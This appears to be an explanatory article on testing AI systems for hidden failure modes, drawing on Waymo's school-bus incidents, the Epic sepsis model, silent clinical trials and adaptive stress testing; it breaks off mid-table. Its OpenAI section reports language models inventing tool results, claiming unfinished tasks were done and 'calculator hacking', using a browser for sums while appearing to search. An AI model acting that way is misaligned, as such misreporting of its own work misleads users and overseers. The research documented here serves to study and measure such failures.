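# Blind-spot testing for AI systems: finding where they fail without warning, and telling the people who use them

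## What a blind spot is and why average scores hide it

A blind spot is a describable kind of input or condition on which an AI system that scores well overall does much worse, without signalling it. Blind-spot testing means searching for blind spots and telling the people who run the system about them. Testers do this for self-driving cars, aircraft, medical software, military systems, image classifiers and language models. A blind spot has to be describable so that someone can recognise the situation before the system fails. A driver can act on "it fails in fog" but not on a list of 150 image files.

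### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses stop traffic with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The taxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of the incident from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

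Waymo gave its explanation that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the filing, the behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which went out broadly in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that change, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the feature then moved the car to clear the path. The fault was on public roads before Waymo found it. Monitoring of cars in service revealed the first known case, and engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A corrected version reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic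 citations and no collisions.

The repair may not have been enough. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road while its buses were running. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin count had reached 23 by late January, with violations continuing after the recall. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine incidents "since May 2025". The August release cannot explain any of those nine that happened before it.

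In one of the later Austin cases, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent the company's remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. These findings are preliminary and come from the federal accident investigators' *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

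All this happened to a fleet with an excellent safety score. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported that Waymo's public statistics covered more than 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Waymo claimed on its website that its cars had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures can be right and still miss illegal passes of school buses, because they count only crashes. A car that passes a school bus and hits nobody adds distance to the record but no crash, so the score, if anything, improves. Breaking the score down doesn't help either if the categories also come from crash data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted collisions into eleven types taken from databases of human crashes, and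 an illegal pass without a collision fits none of them.

### Definitions

The most exact definition of a blind spot comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, start with a classifier f and a set of labelled images D. A blind spot is a subset Ψ of D that meets two conditions. Its members must share a concept that a person can understand, and performance on them must be far worse than on the rest:

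p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ)

Here p is any measure of performance, such as the share of pictures the classifier gets right, and D \ Ψ means everything in D outside Ψ. The first condition rules out trivial answers, such as a collection of the classifier's unrelated mistakes, which is not a blind spot even though the classifier scores zero on it.

The definition leaves two choices to the tester. The sign ≪ carries no number, so the tester must decide how much worse counts as "far worse". The tester must also choose the performance measure p. In the Waymo case, a measure based on collisions and one based on traffic law would rank the same drive differently. The definition also covers only weaknesses that show up in the test set D. If D has no foggy pictures, no subset of it can reveal a weakness in fog. Finally, Plumb and colleagues do not require the failure to be silent. The broader definition given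 at the start does, and that silence is what makes a blind spot dangerous to the people relying on the system.

A slice is a subset of test data whose members share a describable feature, such as all the pictures taken at night. Testers can measure a system's performance on a slice if someone has recorded that feature. Plumb and colleagues point out that such records are scarcer in applied work than in research benchmarks, and that a developer must anticipate every relevant kind of error to collect the right ones.

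The failure region is the set of all inputs or conditions that belong to one blind spot, including those nobody has tried, and it is larger than any slice. For the school buses, it would include every approach angle, road layout and moment in the bus's stop at which a car would wrongly move off. The Atlanta car came from a side street, while the car in Austin in January was travelling the opposite way to the bus on an undivided road. These cases share a situation, but their causes may differ, so a software change can remove one cause and leave part of the region in place. One stated aim of the regulator's November inquiry, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, is to find out what caused the incidents that happened after the fix.

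Operating conditions are the declared range of settings in which a system is meant to work. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and the definition in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes limits on weather, geography and time of day. An operator can change these limits when it finds a weakness. Waymo found that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping, the defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. It also restricted freeway driving after finding a similar problem with closed construction zones. Weather limits suited the flood defect because heavy rain is easy to forecast. The January bus incident happened on a dry road in clear daylight, well within any such limits.

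Representative data include each kind of test case about as often as it will appear in use. Getting such data is harder than it sounds, because the conditions of use change. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies committee that advised the Air Force called it "a certainty" that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and acts on its output, such as a driver, a clinician, an intelligence analyst or a firm that deploys a chatbot. Waymo is both the maker and the operator of its cars. It owned every recalled vehicle, so the recall required no notices to owners. The people with the most reason to want a warning were outside the company, and Atlanta's school district, on its own initiative, told bus drivers to be extra careful when they saw a Waymo near a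 stop.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a tester runs a vision system on 10,000 cases, of which 300 are in fog. The system is right on 98.5% of the ordinary cases and on half of the foggy ones.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 9,555 | 145 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,705 | 295 |

The system scores 97% overall but does no better than chance in fog. A buyer who reads only the overall score won't learn this.

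If a share w of the cases belongs to the blind spot, and the system is right at rate b inside it and rate a outside, the overall score is (1 − w)a + wb. The blind spot lowers the score by w(a − b). Foggy cases make up 3% of the total, so the drop is about 1.5 percentage points. Even if the system had failed on every foggy case, the overall score would have been 95.5%. The average falls so little because fog is rare, which doesn't make a failure in fog any less serious.

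Averages can also mislead about progress. An update might raise accuracy on ordinary cases from 98.5% to 99.2% but lower it in fog from 50% to 30%. The overall score would still rise slightly, from 97.05% to 97.12%, so a team that released whichever version scored higher would release the one that is worse in fog. The score also depends on where the system runs. On a coast where 30% of cases are foggy, the original version would score 84%.

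The last column of the table does show the problem, since fog accounts for 3% of the cases and half of the errors. But a tester can fill in that column only if someone recorded the weather.

### Why the system may give no warning

Many systems report a confidence with each answer, but that confidence may not drop when the system enters a blind spot. In the notation of Plumb and colleagues, a classifier has two parts, g and h. The first turns the picture into a list of numbers that summarises it, and the second turns that summary into a confidence between 0 and 1. Because h has no access to the picture, its confidence can't reflect anything that g leaves out. If fog obscures the faint outline of a pedestrian, g may produce almost the same summary as it would for an empty road, and h will then return the confidence appropriate to an empty road.

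Checking a system's confidence against its results can miss a blind spot if the check is averaged over all cases. Suppose the system in the table reports 97% confidence on every case. It is right on 97% of the 10,000 cases, so its confidence looks accurate. But in fog it is wrong half the time while still reporting 97% confidence. Each of those 150 errors is an unknown unknown, a case that the system gets wrong while reporting high confidence. So is each of the 145 errors outside fog, but those may be scattered mistakes with nothing in common, in which case they don't form a blind spot.

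Software that plans actions can fail with just as little warning. The Waymo cars moved off because their software calculated that they should, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it flagged the calculation as doubtful. Waymo left blank the recall form's field for any warning that can occur. A week earlier, NHTSA had asked the company what warning people inside or outside a car would have had. The January incident is a partial exception, because that car stopped and sent a query to a person, who answered it incorrectly.

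### Three questions for a tester

A tester can ask whether failures exist, what they have in common, and how often they will occur. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A single case is enough to settle the first, as one press report did in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers took until October to settle the second, and it is open again because more incidents followed the fix. The second requires care because the obvious common feature can be the wrong one. Plumb and colleagues cite skin-cancer classifiers whose performance depended on whether a dermatologist had drawn on the skin near the lesion, a feature with no medical meaning.

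Answering the third question requires a failure rate, the share of cases in real use, or in a stated part of it, that end in failure. Calculating that rate requires also counting the cases where nothing went wrong, so NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus. The public figures allow only a rough estimate. In January, Waymo's safety chief spoke of "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, there were about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks covering the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. The true failure rate at stopped buses could be many times higher, because many of those encounters were presumably with buses that had not stopped to load children, and a pass led to a citation only if someone recorded and pursued it.

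A collection of failures, however large, cannot show how often a system succeeds on similar inputs. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method built to find errors returns only the other 10%, so anyone who looks only at those pictures would conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

Five views on how to search for blind spots differ largely in which of these questions they put first. Some people test on a sample of real use to measure how often failures occur, but they learn that a particular failure exists, and what pattern it follows, only when the sample is large enough to contain it several times. Others search simulations for conditions that break the system, to learn whether failures exist, and must find out separately how often those conditions occur in the real world. Others sort known errors into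 describable groups to see what the failures have in common, which depends on someone having collected the errors first. A fourth view relies on people who probe the system by hand, because a person with experience of the work may think to try a situation that is on nobody's list, though a few such finds are little evidence of how often failures occur. The last view is that operators should use a system only in the conditions in which testers have examined it, so that the three questions need answers only for those conditions.

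## The case for testing on a sample of real use

Testers who favour sampling object that, in most other tests, someone chose the cases. A hand-written test covers what its writer thought of, and an adversarial test, built to make a system fail, covers the failures its builders managed to cause. These tests show what can go wrong, but to learn what does go wrong in use, and how often, a tester has to draw cases from real use and give each one the same chance of selection. The share of failures in that sample then estimates the failure rate in use, and the sample can reveal failures nobody anticipated. Sheahan, who works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

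OpenAI's own figures show that results on chosen prompts can differ widely from results in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's existing safety tests with how its models later behaved in ChatGPT. One test uses "challenging prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 replied unsafely to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, but in ordinary use it produced violent content in about 14 replies per 100,000. OpenAI picked the prompts for their difficulty, so a large gap is expected. A more serious problem is that the test can get the direction of a change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe replies to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

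### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues propose replaying old conversations with the new model, a method they call deployment simulation. It goes as follows.

1. The testers take recent conversations with the model now in service and draw user messages from them uniformly at random.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
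3. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. The testers add any important finds to their list of categories and freeze a grader for each. A grader here is a fixed set of instructions with which another language model marks a reply as misbehaviour or not.
6. The share of replies that a grader marks becomes the forecast for that category.
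7. After release, the testers run the same graders on real replies from the new model and compare the two rates.

In the paper's notation, Y is the model in service, X is the candidate, and c is a category of misbehaviour. The method uses r_c(X → Y), the rate at which X misbehaves in conversations that people had with Y, to forecast r_c(X), the rate at which X will misbehave once people are talking to it. This assumes that people will make much the same requests of the new model as of the old one, and that the simulated service works like the real one. The method also covers only one reply at a time. Preliminary experiments with longer simulated exchanges showed no meaningful improvement.

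Developers who test on a sample of real use can cover more kinds of use with more computing, without writing more tests. The conversations also look real to the model because they come from actual users.

### How good the forecasts were

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. Of the 20 categories the graders tracked, 11 concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of a vulnerable user. Most of the other nine concerned dishonest or evasive conduct, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it had not done.

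Before a launch, a developer mainly wants to know whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the categories, and in those nine there were 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Thirteen is a small sample, and three of the six misses by challenging prompts come from a single category, extremism. There, challenging prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model, so they predicted no change. That is a real weakness, but a different one from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right for nine of ten changes and challenging prompts for seven of ten.

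The simulation also produces actual rates. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
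| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The method did best in the first row. Anyone who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have expected only a third as many false tool results as users got. In the last two rows, the forecast got the direction of the change wrong.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with actual rates in 20 categories for each of three releases. Across these 60 pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for a rare misbehaviour as for a common one. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would have been about 7 or 15.

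The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. On the published GPT-5.4 figures alone, forecasts and outcomes correlate at about 0.88. Using the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives a correlation of about 0.87 with the same outcomes.

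Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to formally comparing the simulation with this naive guess, and the simulation did not beat it. They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed counts were under it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Measured by size of error, the simulation was closer than the naive guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

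The team's defence is that the categories that change matter most in a safety review. That is fair, but a developer learns which categories changed only after release. Before then, it has a predicted jump and must decide whether to believe it. OpenAI concedes that such a prediction is harder to trust when the method sometimes makes large errors.

The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 results above come from the second set. The first set did not beat either the naive guess or the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their baselines, although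 each correction made their own method look worse. With those corrections, the advantage over challenging prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which they say nobody should treat as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The best argument for testing on a sample of real use is that it can find failures the testers did not imagine. For example, GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. The behaviour was new, so no test written before GPT-5.1 was likely to cover it. They took conversations that people had had with GPT-5, let GPT-5.1 write the next replies, and ran their audit on the result. The audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. The old conversations needed to contain only the kinds of request that set it off, not examples of the behaviour itself.

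The result also comes from a single case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it before the audit. They call the result limited evidence. Two releases later, their forecast for the same behaviour was their worst. It was too low by a factor of 21, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated service and the real one.

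A rate over all conversations also doesn't fully describe a blind spot, because it measures how often a kind of reply occurs, here calculator hacking, and a blind spot is a kind of input. Suppose that one request in a hundred calls for arithmetic and that calculator hacking occurs only in those requests. An overall rate of 35 per 100,000 would then be 3.5% of the arithmetic requests, which is the figure a firm that used the model for bookkeeping would want to know. To get it, someone has to sort the flagged conversations by what the users asked.

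### What outsiders can do with public data

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's traffic. To test how well an outside auditor could forecast misbehaviour, the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers drew 100,000 of these and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

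Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the old WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. Calculator hacking is one of six categories that mainly concern agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, but such a close match was not typical of the six. Their errors were about 37 times larger than those in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

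Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it made a false statement knowingly, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning either. The average error for misaligned conduct was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared models from different companies, which no developer can do with private logs. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 mark any reply it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misconduct. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

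The result may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The two researchers also give a more cautious reading, that both methods mostly pick up common faults such as made-up facts. Either way, the result counts against the view that only tests on real use are adequate, since an entirely synthetic test put the models in nearly the same order. Sampling real use is still better for measuring how often a failure happens, because a ranking contains no rates.

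They also admit that an OpenAI model judging OpenAI models may be "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An auditor with WildChat can therefore estimate roughly which conversational failures are common and which are rare. But only the developer can check those estimates against real use, and OpenAI has published such a check only for its own models.

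### Whose use, and who is grading

Like any test set, a sample of real use can reveal weaknesses only in the kinds of case it contains. The ChatGPT forecasts use conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from developers who use OpenAI's programming interface or its coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. A model that misread uploaded spreadsheets could therefore show no failures in this test. The sample will also miss anything too rare to appear in it, and OpenAI puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

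Use also changes over time. For the typical category, rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes that OpenAI made to the running service may explain some of that. The team had drawn its conversations from the whole life of the earlier model and now thinks that the most recent ones would have worked better. But recent data can also mislead. If Waymo had tested the August 2025 release that led to its school-bus recall by replaying its July driving, the sample would have contained few stopped school buses, because most schools were closed.

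A subtler weakness is that the same grader marks both the forecast before release and the outcome after it. If the grader overlooks some kind of deception, it overlooks it both times, and the two rates can still agree. Their agreement shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is right. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception depends on models continuing to reason in ways a grader can follow.

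Finally, OpenAI built the models, the method and the graders, holds the data, and has released only totals, so outsiders can't rerun the main result. The paper openly reports its failures, including a naive guess that the method could not beat, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% and left out the naive guess.

### The sepsis model

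In an older case from medicine, a developer tested on plenty of real data and still got the wrong answer. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

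In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

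The counts are more useful to ward staff than the AUC. The model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Roughly 6,900 patients therefore had alerts, and about one in eight of them (843) had sepsis.

The sample was real and large, so the fault lay in how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's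 inputs. A model can score well on such a test by picking up signs that a doctor has already acted, which is of no use to the doctor. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis. The two sides had defined success differently, and Epic's definition inflated the model's score, as a lenient grader would inflate a chatbot's.

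The Epic sepsis model's results also differed between hospitals, so a fair sample of one hospital's patients can't be assumed to represent another's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) is one of several studies that tested the model at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

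Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version triggered the alerts, while the old one kept computing scores that no clinician saw. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

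Even after tuning, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to raise one at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases without any sign that something was wrong. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

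The new accuracy figures leave out some patients for whom the model gave no usable warning. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that window. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases.

### Silent trials

A model in use can also change the records that testers check it against. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders form part of the clinical definition of sepsis. A false alarm can therefore contribute to a recorded case of sepsis, which makes the alarm look correct. The 2026 team acknowledged this risk, though the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the new version came into use. Ideally they would have run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient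 care.

A silent trial, also called a shadow trial, avoids the problem. The model runs on current patients in the hospital where it is meant to be used, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. At each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, a model predicted how long the child would stay. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians until they could compare them with the actual lengths of stay.

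This has an advantage over replaying chats, because the length of a child's stay is known once the child goes home, and no grader has to judge it.

Performance tends to drop at this stage. A system described in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reads clinical notes for signs that a treatment has set off a harmful immune reaction. It ran silently from May to July 2025 on 884 notes and made 31,824 judgements. Its F1 score was 0.76, lower than in tests on older records. F1 combines the share of the system's detections that are real with the share of real cases it detects. The researchers attribute the drop to changes over time in how doctors write notes and which patients they see. The system's severity grades matched those of human reviewers on 62% of the notes.

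The gap can be much wider. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pools studies of software that detects heart attacks from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The software caught 92.3% of heart attacks in studies that used existing records, but 66.2% in studies that followed new patients. Its alarms were right 80.2% of the time in the studies of existing records and 47.7% in the studies of new patients. The two groups of studies covered different systems and hospitals, so the change of method does not explain the whole gap, and the figures for correct alarms are very uncertain. The drop in heart attacks caught is more certain, because the margins of error on those two figures do not overlap.

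Such checks are still unusual. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, 2.5% had links to registered trials that followed new patients, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a major gap in evidence of how products perform locally. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a spokesperson for the same research effort asked for international guidelines on silent trials because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

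Even in medicine, supporters of silent trials combine them with other tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends the silent stage because it reflects the real mix of patients, equipment and working habits. Before the system may influence care, the guide also requires stress tests on difficult images, such as scans that are badly distorted by metal or that show anatomy unlike anything in the training data. A few months of ordinary patients may include very few such images.

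## The case for searching simulations for failures

Dangerous situations may be far too rare in real use for a sample to include enough of them. Testers can't send children into the path of a moving car, and if they wait for it to happen, they learn of the weakness from an accident. Testers who favour simulation model the system's surroundings and use a search program to vary conditions such as wind, traffic or sensor errors until the system fails. They can do this before release without harming anyone, and can replay any failure exactly.

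A mature system rarely fails in random simulations either, so the search has to be directed towards failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites trials of aircraft collision-avoidance software in which about one simulated encounter in 2,800 ended in a near-collision. Most of the computing in such trials goes into encounters that end safely.

Steering the search toward failures creates a problem, because almost any system will fail if the conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. An engineer learns little from a thousand crashes of that kind, so the search must also account for how likely each set of conditions is.

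### Three tasks and three kinds of search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that people tend to confuse. In each, the tester varies disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that can affect the system, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. Here **x** is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, and p(**x**) is how likely that sequence is in real use.

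- Falsification means finding any **x** that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding, among all the sequences that make the system fail, the one with the highest p(**x**).
- Failure probability estimation means calculating how often the system would fail if disturbances occurred with their real frequencies.

Falsification doesn't use p(**x**), so the failure it finds may be very improbable. Most-likely failure analysis finds a more plausible failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate. To estimate the rate, testers often use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

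Every search needs an exact definition of failure. For aircraft, failure might mean that two planes are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The search also works much better with a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between the planes, because the measure shows which safe runs are worth exploring further.

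The survey groups the methods for finding failures into three families. Optimisation treats the sequence of disturbances as a list of numbers and keeps adjusting it to bring the outcome nearer to failure. It needs only a safety score from the simulator for each run, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the scenario. Path planning, which comes from robotics, builds a tree of simulated situations from the start until a branch reaches a failure. It can reuse the early part of a run, but it usually has to return the simulator to an exact earlier situation, which some simulators don't allow. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the next disturbance from the current situation. It handles long scenarios and randomness better, but it needs many runs and its training can be fragile.

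### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing is a reinforcement-learning method for finding the most likely failure. It has these parts:

- a simulator, which contains the system under test and its environment and moves forward one time step at a time. The state at step t is s_t;
- disturbances, x_t, which the search program chooses at each step. A probability model p(x_t | s_t), which experts write or fit to data, gives the likelihood of each choice in the current state;
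- a failure set E, which contains every state that counts as a failure.

The objective is to choose x_0, x_1, …, x_(T−1) so as to

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), subject to s_T ∈ E.

In words, the program looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Reinforcement learning, however, maximises a sum of rewards and has no place for a condition such as "must end in E". Lee and colleagues therefore turn the objective into a reward:

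- if the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus, R_E;
- if the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing;
- at every earlier step, it receives log p(x_t | s_t).

Adding the logs of the step probabilities gives the log of the whole run's probability, so the run with the highest sum is also the most probable one. If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than any safe run, so once the program finds a failure, it searches for a more probable one.

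To choose which disturbances to try, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores past runs as a branching tree. At each branching point, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward from that branch so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the branching point, and c is a constant set by the tester. The second term favours branches that it has rarely tried. From time to time the program also adds a new branch, and it completes each new run with random disturbances.

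The method treats the system as a black box, so a tester can use it on software whose workings are secret. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their search could not set the disturbances directly, so it chose the starting number, or seed, of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds produce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds.

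Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that knowing the most likely failure also limits how likely any other failure can be. This is true of single runs if the search has found the most likely failure, though they warn that the search can settle on a less likely one. It doesn't limit the total probability of failure, because a thousand slightly different failing runs may each be less likely than the one the search returned but together be much more likely.

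### A car and a pedestrian

In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second (about 40 km/h) is 35 metres from a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks at 1 metre per second. The search program controls how the pedestrian moves and how wrong the car's sensors are, and a collision counts as failure.

If the car detects the pedestrian at once, it can stop at the crossing by braking gently, at about 1.8 metres per second squared. If sensor errors hide the pedestrian for two seconds, it must brake at about 5 metres per second squared. If they hide the pedestrian for two and a half seconds, it must brake at about 9, close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. A fairly short run of sensor errors is therefore enough to cause a collision, and the search has to find such a run.

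A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the reward leads there. The run lasts three seconds. Each second, the sensors work normally with probability 0.9 or give a badly wrong position with probability 0.1. Independently, the pedestrian keeps walking with probability 0.9 or abruptly changes pace with probability 0.1. The bonus for a failure is 100.

| Run | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
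|---|---|---|---|---|
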